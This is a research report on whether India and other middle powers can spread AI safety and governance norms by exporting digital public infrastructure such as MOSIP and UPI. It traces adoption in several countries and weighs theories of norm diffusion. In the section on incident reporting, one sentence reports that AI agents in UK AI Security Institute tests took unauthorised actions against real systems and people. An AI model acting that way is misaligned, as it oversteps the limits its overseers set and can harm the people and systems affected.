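# Can middle powers shape AI safety norms by exporting digital public infrastructure?

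## What are digital public infrastructure, middle powers and AI safety norms?

Ethiopia's government runs its national identity register, Fayda, on free software from a university in Bangalore, India, and nearly 50 million people have signed up. India builds none of the world's leading AI models, but it shares systems like this with other governments. They have attracted interest in developing countries as an alternative to the company-led approach of the United States and the state-led approach of China. The question is whether a country in India's position can set rules for AI through the infrastructure it exports, and whether such rules could apply to the most powerful models as well as the everyday use of AI in public offices.

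### The Ethiopian case

Fayda, Ethiopia's digital ID system, gives each registered resident a number. *Ethiopia's Digital ID Ecosystem*, by the country's National ID Program, describes the process. A person provides basic details, documents and biometrics (body measurements such as fingerprints). A central system looks for errors and duplicates, then sends the person a number by text message or email. Banks and ministries can then ask the system whether someone is who they claim to be. The system had handled more than 160 million of these identity checks by August 2026, according to the Ethiopian state news agency in *Faydaverse Ushers in New Era of Ethiopia's Digital Sovereignty and Inclusive Growth* (allAfrica, 2026).

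The underlying software is the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP). In 2019 Ethiopia's government asked a team to work out how to build a national ID, and the team came across MOSIP in a webinar. Yodahe Zemichael, who directs the programme, recalled in Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) that his engineers took the code from a public website and began reworking it before Ethiopia had any formal agreement with its makers. They tried it on 5,000 civil-service volunteers, then on 100,000 people in the field, and adapted it to the Amharic language and the Ethiopian calendar. Zemichael wanted control, so that no foreign vendor could hold the register hostage. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's entry *MOSIP Modular Open Source Identity Platform* records an open licence that lets anyone use and change the code.

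MOSIP is separate from Aadhaar, India's own biometric identity number, though the two are easy to confuse. *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) describes the software on offer abroad as the platform underlying Aadhaar, which is wrong for MOSIP. Biometric Update explains that Aadhaar's design was too specific to India for other countries to copy, so a group around the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore wrote a new platform and launched it in 2018. The Gates Foundation, which helped fund the work, gives the same account. The best-known Indian infrastructure abroad therefore comes from a university with philanthropic funding, and the Indian state cannot shut it off.

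### Digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared software systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build their own services. Like roads and power lines, it is meant to serve everyone without favouring any particular use. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) places DPI between the physical layer of cables and data centres and the applications people use, such as a benefits portal or a shopping app.

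*Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023) dates the current form of the term "digital public infrastructure" (DPI) to 2022. India used its presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, to get the term into the New Delhi declaration of September 2023 (published by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto). In the declaration, the leaders described DPI as "an evolving concept" and "a set of shared digital systems". The public and private sectors both build and use these systems, which rest on secure and resilient foundations and can deliver services to a whole society. The systems can use open standards and open-source software but need not.

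That looseness was the price of agreement. After the first negotiating meeting in February 2023, few people expected any consensus, Chaudhuri reports, and it took until June to bring nineteen of the twenty delegations round. Several had private companies to protect, so the ministers' text of August allowed proprietary software explicitly. The ministers also wrote into their definition that legal frameworks govern DPI and that it should respect human rights. The leaders, three weeks later, moved rights and privacy out of the definition into a separate sentence about what good DPI can achieve. On their wording, a payment system with no privacy law behind it is still DPI. (India itself has no statute that defines the term.)

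The declaration came with a "voluntary and suggested" framework for governing such systems. Chaudhuri, who then directed a think tank that co-hosts a technology summit with India's foreign ministry, argues that a framework of this kind needs no enforcement because its value lies in a common vocabulary. That may be true of a vocabulary, but the argument does not extend to rules. In the declaration, the leaders also reaffirm the G20's 2019 AI principles and promise a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. The declaration covers AI and DPI in separate paragraphs, none of which mentions both.

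### India's layers and who runs them

Indians call their set of systems India Stack, after the engineers' term for layered software. Xavier's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* lists Aadhaar, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and DigiLocker as the three main parts. Most descriptions add the Account Aggregator system for financial data.

Aadhaar is a random twelve-digit number that proves identity but gives no right to citizenship. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a statutory body under the IT ministry, runs the system and had generated about 1.43 billion numbers by September 2025. According to UIDAI's *About Your Aadhaar*, any resident can enrol for free by giving their name, date of birth or age, gender and address, along with ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph of their face. To use Aadhaar, a person gives the number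 and then scans a finger or their face, or enters a one-time code. UIDAI checks this against its records and replies yes or no or, if the person consents, shares their basic details.

India's UPI moves money between bank accounts in seconds. A user can link accounts at several banks to one phone app, pay a person or a shop, and send or schedule a request for payment (Digital India, *Unified Payment Interface (UPI)*). The network handled about 242 billion transactions in the financial year 2025–26, up from 17.8 million in its first year, according to finance ministry figures in News On AIR's *UPI is now 10 years old* (2026). The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company set up by the central bank and the Indian Banks' Association, runs UPI (NPCI, *About Us*).

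A statutory authority runs Aadhaar, while a company, NPCI, runs UPI. Rajkotwala and Jadhav emphasize this difference. NPCI writes the network's rules, decides who may join, and promotes its own payment app, BHIM, which competes with the apps it supervises, yet no law classes it as a regulator. "The Indian model" therefore offers other countries at least two forms of ownership to choose from.

DigiLocker, which belongs to the IT ministry, is an online wallet for official documents. A user gets a driving licence or school certificate directly from the office that issued it and shares the digital copy with an employer or police officer, who can trust it without a stamp.

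The Account Aggregator system runs through several companies that the Reserve Bank of India licenses as go-betweens. When a shopkeeper applies for a loan, the lender sends a request through an aggregator, naming the records it wants, the purpose and the period. The shopkeeper reads the request on her phone and approves or refuses it. If she approves, her bank sends the records encrypted, and the aggregator passes them on without being able to read them. The legal requirement of consent is built into the software, which Indian officials call a "techno-legal" approach.

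### One welfare payment

For example, PM-KISAN, a central government scheme, pays landholding farm families 2,000 rupees three times a year. To receive the money, a farmer registers with her Aadhaar number and land details, and confirms her identity with a code, a fingerprint or a face scan. Officials then check that she qualifies and put her on the payment list.

The list goes through the government's bank to NPCI's Aadhaar Payments Bridge System, a payment system that Vikaspedia lists alongside UPI. The bridge holds a table that matches each Aadhaar number to one bank. It looks up the farmer's number and forwards the payment to her bank, which credits the account she has linked to the number. The ministry doesn't need her account details, which is why UIDAI calls the number a "Financial Address". If she has linked accounts at two banks, the money goes to the one she linked last.

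She can then draw cash from a village agent who carries a fingerprint reader. Her fingerprint goes to UIDAI, which confirms the match, and her bank releases the money. Or she can pay the seed merchant by UPI. If she later applies for a loan, DigiLocker can supply her papers, and an account aggregator can show the lender that the instalments arrive.

AI can be used at several points on this route. Face-matching software is built with machine learning, and PM-KISAN answers farmers' questions through an AI chatbot. A government could add a model that flags suspicious claims. Engin and colleagues note that such additions introduce weaknesses, and that face and fingerprint systems, for example, work less well for some groups of people than for others. A failed match or a false flag can stop a farmer's payment.

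### Middle powers

International relations scholars use "middle power" for states that rank below the great powers but still have considerable influence. They have never agreed on where to draw the line. Some go by economic and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or what a country calls itself. India is hard to classify by any of these criteria. It has the world's largest population and nuclear weapons, and its leaders talk of becoming a "leading power". Xavier lists Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as democratic middle powers and says that none of them has India's scale or ambition. Many writers call India a rising power, and some call it a great power.

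This report uses the narrower sense of "middle power" found in work on AI: a country or bloc that hosts no developer of frontier models but has influence through its market, region or diplomacy. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and includes India among its twenty jurisdictions. Earlier writers had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the sample.

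Under their test, a jurisdiction qualifies as a middle power if no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) by 30 July 2026, according to outside estimates. France and Canada qualify because Mistral and Cohere fall below that figure. The United Kingdom also qualifies, presumably because Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, has an American parent company. One weakness of a fixed threshold is that, as computing gets cheaper, a company may pass it while still well behind the leaders. India clearly qualifies in 2026, but one large training run by an Indian company could change that. The label describes only India's position in the AI industry, not its overall rank in the world.

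### Norms for using AI and norms for AI safety

In political science, a norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave. Those who depart from it feel they owe an explanation, and others criticise them if they give none. A law can state a norm, but a norm can also exist without a law. A software default is not in itself a norm. Nobody had grounds to complain when Ethiopia's engineers departed from MOSIP's settings by putting in their own calendar, though many people would have if the engineers had put fingerprints online. Exported software therefore spreads a norm only if its adopters also take on the expectation.

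An AI governance norm is any shared rule or expectation about how people build, buy or use AI. One source of such norms is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal departments to assess how an automated system could affect people's rights, as Engin and colleagues describe. Another is a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice on the use of AI in the country's courts. Each country wrote its rules for its own officials. The rules become international norms to the extent that other governments come to expect the same of themselves and each other.

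AI safety norms are governance norms about testing, limiting and reporting dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate it. California's Senate Bill 53 imposes duties concerning "critical safety incidents" on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

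The practical difference is who has to act. A ministry that puts a chatbot on its benefits portal can insist on a human appeal, keep records and switch the chatbot off, but it cannot change what the model is capable of. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the harm may occur anywhere the model is used. Diplomatic texts tend not to separate the two kinds of safety. The G20 leaders listed safety alongside fairness, privacy and human oversight, and did not say whether they meant a safe benefits system or a safe model. Evidence that a country has influenced rules for the portal is therefore weak evidence that it has influenced rules for the model.

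Schwab and colleagues compare jurisdictions by four functions of safety rules. The earliest is assessing systemic risk, meaning what a model could do to a whole sector or society rather than to one user. Examples might include a frontier model helping with biological weapons, or a fraud detector shared by every bank on a payment network failing everywhere at once.

Model evaluation means measuring what a model does or checking whether a developer's claims about it are true. It includes tests for hacking ability, as well as outside audits if the rule specifies what the auditor must examine.

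A prohibition can target a capability, a use or an outcome, and the choice determines how it can be enforced. A ban on models that can design nerve agents calls for testing models before release. A ban on scanning protesters' faces calls for policing whoever does the scanning. If the law forbids only a harmful outcome, the authorities can act only after the harm has happened and they have learned of it.

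Serious incident reporting is meant to reveal when something goes wrong with an AI system. The study uses a high threshold from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, grave violations of rights, and serious damage to property, communities or the environment. It excludes near misses. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. A reporting duty with this threshold would have covered only those that caused harm on that scale.

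## How many countries use India's systems, and what do they use them for?

Published totals of India's digital partners often combine countries where a minister has only signed a memorandum with countries where millions of people use the software to prove who they are. The difference matters for AI because a government that has signed but installed nothing has no Indian system to attach a rule to. After signing, a country goes through a trial and a national rollout before the software is in routine use, and many countries have stopped or paused at one of these stages.

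### Memoranda and catalogues

In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in India's IT ministry, told parliament that India had signed memoranda of understanding with 24 countries to share its digital systems, according to IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026). An undated notice from the ministry's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), *India has signed MoU / agreements with 23 countries*, had put the count at 23. The division said the agreements were mainly for the "replication and adoption" of Indian platforms.

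By Prasada's account, the memoranda set up cooperation on training, workshops, expert consultations and studies of a country's readiness, and on developing and piloting digital services. He mentioned no duty to install anything, and no rules on AI or data protection. He named only two countries out of 24 that had got beyond talks, though his answer may have left cases out. Kenya has signed an agreement to implement DigiLocker, the document wallet, and work has begun on a basic DigiLocker for Cuba. Seven more countries, among them Laos, Armenia and Colombia, were discussing Indian software for telemedicine, hospitals and office files.

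Kenya also signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ethiopia's engineers downloaded MOSIP's code from a public website without asking anyone. The Indian state seems to control its own exports more tightly than MOSIP does, and so far it has exported much less.

The exports with the most users come from outside the ministry. NPCI International Payments Limited (NIPL), a subsidiary of the company that runs UPI, handles payments abroad. The university in Bangalore looks after MOSIP. Another of the university's projects, the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, works with 65 government departments around the world on plans for such systems, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP Connect 2026 targets sustainability, practical use cases for digital ID* (2026).

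India also runs two catalogues of digital systems. India Stack Global, a website that Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened in 2022, presents Aadhaar, UPI, DigiLocker and other Indian platforms to foreign governments. The Global DPI Repository is broader because other countries can volunteer their own systems. The G20 leaders took note of India's plan for the repository in their 2023 declaration, and India opened it that November. An entry in either catalogue is evidence that a system exists and that its owner is willing to talk about it, but not that anyone abroad has adopted it.

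In August 2026 India proposed another DPI repository, this time to BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. IANS's *India presents DPI repository, pilot projects at BRICS ICT Track Meeting* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in Pune, Indian officials circulated a concept note on the repository and on joint pilot projects. The members' guiding principles include openness, interoperability and privacy, but also "digital sovereignty and national ownership" and respect for domestic laws, which is unsurprising in a group that includes China and Russia. A repository on those terms would let members share software while each kept its own rules, so it is unlikely to produce a common norm on AI.

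### Paying by UPI abroad

Sources disagree on how many countries have UPI. *PM Modi Sets Next Goal For UPI* (Pandey, 2026) reported Modi's figure of eleven in September. *The UPI Gambit* (Singh, 2026) also gives eleven but names twelve. The extra one is Uzbekistan, which signed up on 30 August and where India's foreign ministry expected the service to start within a year. *Ten Years of UPI* (CSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives eight but lists ten partnerships, including Malaysia and Israel, which Singh leaves out. Eight countries appear on both lists: Bhutan, France, Mauritius, Nepal, Qatar, Singapore, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates. India aims to have UPI in twenty countries by 2029.

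In most of these places, "live" means that Indian visitors can pay in some shops. Rediff's *How UPI Integration In Uzbekistan Benefits Indian Travellers* (2026) describes how this works in Uzbekistan. The traveller uses her Indian app to scan UZQR, the country's standard payment code, and the money goes from her Indian bank account to the shop through Humo, the Uzbek national payment system. She needs neither foreign cash nor an international card. Uzbek customers pay as they did before, and India has no part in running the Uzbek system it connects to.

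Very few UPI payments cross borders. Singh reports 1.486 million cross-border payments in the financial year 2025–26, nearly double the 755,000 of the year before, but only roughly one in 160,000 of the 242 billion payments that UPI handled in all. CSIS calls the expansion abroad "slow at best" and blames limited capacity and incompatible systems.

Modi next wants to link UPI with more countries that have large Indian communities or strong trade with India. This is a sensible way to help Indians send money home and pay for things on holiday, but a government can welcome Indian shoppers without any interest in how India runs its public systems.

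The link with Nepal goes further. Since June 2026, people in either country have been able to send each other money using a phone number or a UPI address, at first through selected banks, according to IANS's *UPI-NPI linkage goes live for real-time cross border payments in Nepal* (2026). The link connects UPI to Nepal's own National Payments Interface, but each country still runs its own network.

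### Countries that build on UPI's technology

A few governments want the technology itself, for domestic payments. Namibia has got furthest. Its central bank signed an agreement with NIPL in May 2024 for help developing an instant payment system like UPI (NPCI, 2024). In a pilot two years later, the central bank's banking department exchanged real-money payments with Bank Windhoek, Letshego Bank and Nampost, the postal operator, according to Bank of Namibia's *Namibia's Instant Payment Solution Successfully Completes Pilot Testing Ahead of Phased Go-Live* (2026).

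Namibia's WayaMe payment network runs on Indian technology licensed from NIPL (The Brief, 2026). On 17 June 2026 Bank Windhoek used it to pay its first batch of government grants, to customers whom the state classes as marginalised. At launch the network handled only these grants. Tlhage (2026), in *Bank Windhoek, Letshego go live on WayaMe network*, reported that more types of grant would follow, and then transfers between individuals and payments to shops.

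A subsidiary of Namibia's central bank operates WayaMe, whereas NPCI, which runs UPI, is not part of India's central bank. The Bank of Namibia regards its direct role as temporary and plans to hand the platform to the industry once fees have fallen and more people have access. Namibia may therefore end up with an arrangement closer to India's, though for its own reasons.

Peru is still building a retail payments platform with UPI's software, which its central bank agreed with NPCI to use on 4 June 2024. The project may take up to 33 months, until March 2027, according to the bank (BCRP, 2024). The platform will be voluntary and will add to existing payment services. In March 2026 the bank was arranging eleven days of training with NPCI in Chennai, Hyderabad and Mumbai on how to develop, certify and monitor the platform, according to a board resolution (BCRP, 2026).

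Trinidad and Tobago is at an earlier stage. Its high commissioner in India said in September 2026 that his government was pursuing a UPI-based system under an agreement with NIPL. Open Magazine's *Trinidad and Tobago Set to Become First Caribbean Nation* (2026) noted that he was describing work towards a system, not a launch.

These agreements matter more than the traveller schemes because a country that moves its own wages and benefits over Indian technology will need NIPL's help for years. That gives India a regular working relationship with the country's central bank, though it may not give India any say over the rules. So far, one country has a limited service and two have yet to start.

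### What MOSIP took from Aadhaar

India's larger export is its identity software, MOSIP. The developers took from Aadhaar the general idea of a single biometric number that banks and ministries can check. Nandan Nilekani, the software billionaire who had led Aadhaar's creation, supported the work. The new software is divided into modules for tasks such as enrolment, issuing credentials and checking identity, which a country can adopt separately or together.

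The modules addressed a problem that African officials knew well. When MOSIP's makers presented the platform at the ID4Africa conference in 2018, many governments depended on a single company for their identity systems and could not switch suppliers without great difficulty. Biometric Update reports that Uganda's contract with its vendor ran out. Rosemary Kisembo, who heads the country's identity authority, said the old system was good but a "black box" because its owner had to open it whenever Uganda wanted a change. Sierra Leone complained about the annual licence fee.

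Uganda then changed MOSIP a great deal. The software comes with ten data fields per person, and Uganda's version has up to 150. By default, it also gives a number to every resident, as Aadhaar does in India. Uganda's constitution treats citizens and foreigners differently, so the authority dropped that approach and added a module that sorts applicants and issues different numbers to each group.

MOSIP's parts can be used separately, so "using MOSIP" can mean very different things. Cambodia is rolling out only eSignet, the component that lets people log in to services with an identity they already have. Peru has tried eSignet together with Inji, a digital wallet for credentials. Neither country has put its population register on MOSIP.

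### From pilot to rollout

A country usually begins by signing a memorandum with MOSIP, which is separate from the Indian government's 24 memoranda. A pilot follows, which costs the country nothing, lasts three to four months and registers perhaps two or three thousand people, according to Sanjith Sundaram, who manages MOSIP's partners. MOSIP's commercial partners lend fingerprint readers and the software that searches for duplicates, and local engineers learn to run the system. In most cases the data is deleted afterwards. The country is not obliged to continue and may buy a proprietary system instead.

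If it does continue, the hard part starts. The government has to find the money, choose devices and hire a systems integrator, a firm that fits the pieces together. MOSIP keeps an online marketplace of suppliers whose products have passed its compatibility tests, but advises governments to check the biometrics' performance themselves. Then the government opens enrolment centres, trains staff and connects the agencies that will use the system. Sundaram advises connecting services early, so that people have a reason to register. Morocco was the first country to sign, in August 2018. It tested enrolment from December 2021 and finished its national rollout in 2022. In between, it had to prepare about 1,600 centres in eight months and train more than 5,000 people.

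Countries that already have a register have to move its records to the new system. Uganda's old servers were failing and spare parts were unavailable, and Kisembo feared that one mistake would lose all the data. It took three months to copy the data to a safe place before the migration could begin. Sierra Leone, which had already registered 93 per cent of its people, split its pilot evenly between new enrolments and existing records. Everything worked, including taking usable fingerprints from five-year-olds. The country was still preparing its national switch when its deputy director of identity spoke to Biometric Update.

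At the end of 2025, MOSIP (2025) counted 29 partner countries. Fourteen were in national rollout, seven had completed pilots and eight had pilots in progress. If every rollout began with a pilot, two-thirds of the countries that completed one have moved to national rollout, which fits Sundaram's remark that most do.

The fourteen countries in "rollout" were at different stages. They include Cambodia, with its login component, Nigeria, which was still moving its data, and Burkina Faso and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where MOSIP said it was supporting the early stages that year. In February 2026 MOSIP officials listed five countries as "accelerating scale" and another seven as ready to implement. Five is therefore a better estimate than fourteen of the number of countries where enrolment on MOSIP was growing quickly.

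The Indian state is most closely involved with MOSIP in Sri Lanka. India is paying part of the cost through grants, on condition that Sri Lanka picks an Indian firm as its main integrator. A Sri Lankan company will take over once the system is running, and a Sri Lankan government department owns the register. The published terms set no comparable condition on how Sri Lanka may use the data or any AI it adds later. Elsewhere, MOSIP projects are becoming less closely tied to India, because suppliers have begun to pitch MOSIP to governments on their own and bring in the Bangalore team afterwards.

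### Where the 161 million people live

At the end of 2025, 161 million people were registered on systems that use MOSIP's software. Nine months earlier, the total was 130 million people in 26 countries, according to *Journey Towards a Billion IDs*, a presentation by MOSIP leaders Rajagopalan, Santhanam and Narayanan. The number of people rose by about a quarter while only three countries joined: Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Senegal and South Africa.

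Most people registered on MOSIP-based systems are in two countries. The World Bank, which helps governments with identity projects, reports 80 million registered in the Philippines, which MOSIP calls its largest rollout, and 36.6 million in Ethiopia. Together they come to 116.6 million, or 72 per cent of MOSIP's total. The dates may not match exactly, because the World Bank gives none for its figures and MOSIP's total is for December 2025. The head of Ethiopia's programme gave Biometric Update a lower figure of 32 million, which would make the share just under 70 per cent.

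Adding the next two countries nearly exhausts the total.

| Country | People registered | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 80 million | World Bank |
| Ethiopia | 36.6 million | World Bank |
| Morocco | 23 million | Biometric Update |
| Uganda | 20 million | MOSIP |
| These four | 159.6 million | |
| All countries, end of 2025 | 161 million | MOSIP |

The sum is only approximate, because the four figures come from different months and Uganda's counts records that the authority moved from its old system. (By 2026 it had moved 28 million.) But even with generous allowances, the other 25 partner countries can have accounted for only a few million people in total. Most of the dozens of countries that an Indian official might cite therefore contribute little to the figure of 161 million people.

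Some lists overstate the reach further. The map in a presentation by Rajagopalan and his co-authors shows each country's whole population and gives a "total reach" of 954.8 million, but only about one in seven of those people had an identity on a MOSIP system at the time. The total included Nigeria's 223.8 million people, although Nigeria's register still ran on other software. It also included Mexico's 128.5 million because of a pilot that looked for duplicate entries in the existing population register.

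The real total will soon jump as well, because Nigeria is moving the records of more than 124 million people to MOSIP. On the 2025 figures, that would bring the total to about 285 million, with Nigeria accounting for more than two-fifths. MOSIP would handle far more records, but almost everyone added would already have been on a register.

### How much people use the registers

The number of identity checks is a better guide to daily use than the number of registrations, because people register only once and an ID number has little effect on its holder if nobody asks for it. By March 2025 the Philippine system had performed about 39 million checks, roughly one for every two people registered. Ethiopia's system, Fayda, had performed 160 million by August 2026 for nearly 50 million people, or more than three each. Ethiopia has fewer people registered than the Philippines but appears to use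 its register more, although the two programmes may not count checks in the same way. Ethiopia's enrolment is behind schedule, as it had planned to register 63 million people by July.

The World Bank credits the Philippine ID system with eight million new bank accounts and with cutting the time to process a benefit from four days to one. In Zambia, MOSIP's login component confirms the identity of people in a drought insurance programme, using the country's existing database.

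Morocco's use bears most directly on AI. Its MOSIP register serves only social programmes, and a separate police-run card remains the national identity document. A household that wants help must also join a second register, the RSU. The Interior Ministry checks what the household reports about its circumstances against records from the water, electricity and telephone companies. The system then scores the household's standard of living, and each programme decides whether the score is low enough to qualify. Morocco is thus automating welfare decisions on top of software from India, but it chooses the data and the cut-offs itself.

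MOSIP affects which features Morocco can add. Officials want to let claimants prove their identity with a face scan, which relies on machine learning, instead of the one-time codes they use now. MOSIP has a secure version of this, but only in a newer release than Morocco runs, so the ministry must upgrade first. MOSIP's team in Bangalore therefore influences when the AI feature becomes available and how secure it is, while the ministry decides whether to turn it on and what happens to claimants whose faces the software fails to recognise.

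### Pix and X-Road

Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has also drawn interest abroad. Brazil's central bank launched Pix, which is much like UPI, in November 2020. The bank owns and runs the system and requires large banks to take part. Brazil has no counterpart to NIPL that licenses the technology to foreign central banks, but private payment companies let Brazilian tourists pay by Pix in shops in Argentina and Portugal. Colombia's central bank studied Pix before launching its own system, Bre-B, in 2025.

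The Brief counts about fifty countries with instant payments, and most set them up without Indian or Brazilian software. A central bank can copy the idea of a cheap public payment network, and even the rule that big banks must join, without using any foreign code. This influence may well be larger than a list of licences would show, but it is much harder to credit to any one country.

Estonia's X-Road is a closer match for MOSIP, because other governments run the software itself. X-Road, in use since 2001, lets one office query another's database over an encrypted connection and logs each request, so the data doesn't have to be stored centrally. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, which is some evidence that a country needn't be large to supply public software. Cambodia's data exchange also runs on X-Road, and its login component comes from MOSIP. This mix of Estonian and Indian parts should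 discourage anyone hoping to export a complete way of governing technology, because the freedom to mix is a large part of what attracts the governments that adopt these systems.

Estonia has gone further than India in sharing control. In 2017 it founded a joint institute with Finland to maintain X-Road's core, so Finland helps decide how the software develops. Iceland later joined. MOSIP's adopters can alter their own copies, as Uganda did, but the university still controls the main version. In February 2026 Nagarajan Santhanam, who leads MOSIP's outreach, said he expected a council of adopting countries to start work that year.

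## Do countries that adopt the software also adopt India's rules?

So far, countries that adopt the software have mostly not adopted India's rules. Ethiopia, the Philippines, Morocco and Sri Lanka have all chosen MOSIP for an identity system, but their data protection laws owe far more to Europe than to India. The Philippine and Moroccan laws are older than the software. These countries may have taken from India a way of organising public services and some of the vocabulary that goes with it, but the World Bank was recommending much the same arrangement at the time.

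### How infrastructure could carry rules

Lawyers have argued since the 1990s that software regulates people much as law does, because it fixes what they can and cannot do, an idea the American scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised with the phrase "code is law". On this view, whoever writes the code of a national identity system also writes some of the country's rules. The Atlantic Council's *How Nepal, Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh are deciding* lists some of the decisions involved: who counts as a person, who authorises a transaction and who has access to which data. Governments make these decisions when they first install a system and find them hard to reopen.

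The simplest way for software to carry a rule abroad is through a default setting, which applies unless someone changes it. MOSIP's developers built in several defaults that reflect a view of privacy: the system collects little about each person, asks for consent and encrypts what it holds. Rahul Matthan, an Indian technology lawyer, argues that India governs its own infrastructure in this way (cited in Teevan, Pouyé and Kamath, *From India Stack to EuroStack*, 2025). A ministry that leaves the settings alone follows the rule without having debated it. But Uganda changed both the data fields and the numbering.

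Technical standards are harder to avoid, because new equipment has to work with what a country already has. Products in MOSIP's marketplace go through compatibility tests, and a company can also seek a higher certificate, for which an outside laboratory tests the product. Those tests cover liveness detection, the ability to tell a living face or finger from a photograph or a mould. MOSIP plans to add liveness requirements to the marketplace, according to Biometric Update. Liveness detectors are commonly machine-learning models, so liveness testing is the closest MOSIP comes to a rule on AI. It applies to only one narrow kind of AI, and governments can still buy products outside the marketplace.

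Governments can also copy laws. India's 2021 rules for social media companies turned up, in part, in a Bangladeshi draft a year later.

Training works more slowly. MOSIP had trained over 2,500 people by the end of 2025. It is trying to set up a centre of excellence at a Moroccan university and has held talks with universities in Addis Ababa and Manila. Engineers mainly learn to run the system, though they presumably also pick up their teachers' idea of what a normal identity system looks like. Similarly, China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital projects abroad, began with cables and telecoms networks and since 2023 has turned towards AI governance diplomacy, standards and training, according to the research lab DFRLab (2026).

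Finally, a country that shares its systems may win support in international forums. The Sunday Guardian's *Decoding digital public infrastructure for India's future* reports that India and the EU have "pledged to promote DPI solutions to third countries". In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which names DPI as a driver of development. Teevan and colleagues point out that the members also said there are "multiple models" and that each society will use such systems according to its own priorities. India thus got its term into a UN text, but each country can interpret the term as it likes.

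### The Beijing effect

The most developed theory of influence through infrastructure concerns China. In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz (2021) asked how the Digital Silk Road affects the way other countries govern data. They were unconvinced by the usual answer, "digital authoritarianism", which holds that China exports censorship and surveillance along with the equipment. That answer assumes that there is a single Chinese model to export, that undemocratic governments are interchangeable, and that China alone drives the process.

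Erie and Streinz describe three ways China shapes digital rules abroad. Some governments admire the Chinese idea of "data sovereignty", the state's authority over data within its territory, and copy it without being asked. Chinese companies help to write technical standards, such as those for 5G phone networks, and foreign firms adopt them so that their products will work with Chinese ones. Chinese companies also build the networks and platforms that poorer countries are using to go digital. China promotes its approach in each case, but Erie and Streinz judge that demand from host governments matters most. The Brussels effect depends instead on companies choosing to apply EU rules everywhere, and few foreign companies want to do that with China's rules.

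Erie and Streinz tested the idea through interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. They found that Pakistan had not copied Chinese statutes, but its emerging data rules resembled China's in putting national security ahead of citizens' privacy. This is plausible but weak evidence of Chinese influence, because many governments with powerful security services set the same priority without Beijing's help.

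The emphasis on demand fits India's case, since Sierra Leone, Uganda and Ethiopia all chose MOSIP to gain control of their own systems. Zemichael, who runs Ethiopia's programme, told Biometric Update that because the code is open, the data of more than 100 million Ethiopians stays in Ethiopian data centres, subject only to Ethiopian law.

Erie and Streinz call data sovereignty "illusory" for most developing countries that buy from China, because the companies that supply the systems answer, to varying degrees, to the Chinese party-state. A country that runs its own copy of MOSIP has no such supplier, so Ethiopia's claim to sovereignty is more credible than that of a government whose network belongs to a Chinese firm. India's hold over Ethiopia is also weaker, because the open licence that makes MOSIP attractive removes most of the leverage that a country exporting its norms would want.

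It is hard to trace where a country got the idea of digital sovereignty. *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (Carrozza, 2025) reports that official Chinese writing presents the Digital Silk Road as a vehicle for "cyber sovereignty". Modi has described India Stack as a "sovereign, self-owned technology stack". An African minister who talks about digital sovereignty may have got the idea from either country, or from years of dealing with a vendor that controlled access to the government's systems.

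### The Delhi effect and local reworking

In *Regional Power, Policy Shaping and Digital Futures*, Liu and Mohan describe a "Delhi effect" alongside the Brussels and Beijing effects. They treat all three as "norm externalization", in which one jurisdiction's rules, standards or ways of governing influence another's. This can happen through markets or deliberate policy, or because the receiving country lacks the capacity or power to do otherwise. They write that India's version leads other developing countries to adopt population-wide digital welfare schemes with open standards and systems that work together.

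A country could copy this type of scheme in full, with a biometric register, linked bank accounts and direct payments, and still write its own law on who may see the data or whether a claimant can appeal. Sajjanhar (2025), in *India's Digital Infrastructure Is Going Global*, argues that exported systems carry an "institutional template" with assumptions about how a state should work and what counts as legitimate data. Her argument is persuasive about habits of government. If a state can pay benefits only to people whose fingerprints match, officials will tend to treat a match as the natural test of a claim. The argument is less persuasive about formal rules, because adopting countries have written their own.

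An older theory explains why they might. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* examines how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) responded to two imported proposals in the 1990s. One, which originated in Cold War Europe, was that countries become safer by building security together with their rivals. ASEAN's members reworked it to suit their informal style and helped create a new security body for the wider region. The other proposal, to loosen their rule against interfering in one another's affairs, failed and left only some weak policy instruments.

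Acharya's explanation is that leaders could adapt the security idea to strengthen institutions they already valued, whereas the other idea threatened one of those institutions. He calls this reworking "localisation". He took the concept from historians of early Southeast Asia, who held that local rulers had sought out Indian ideas of kingship to boost their own authority, kept what suited them and dropped the rest. On this account, countries normally accept part of a foreign norm and change part of it.

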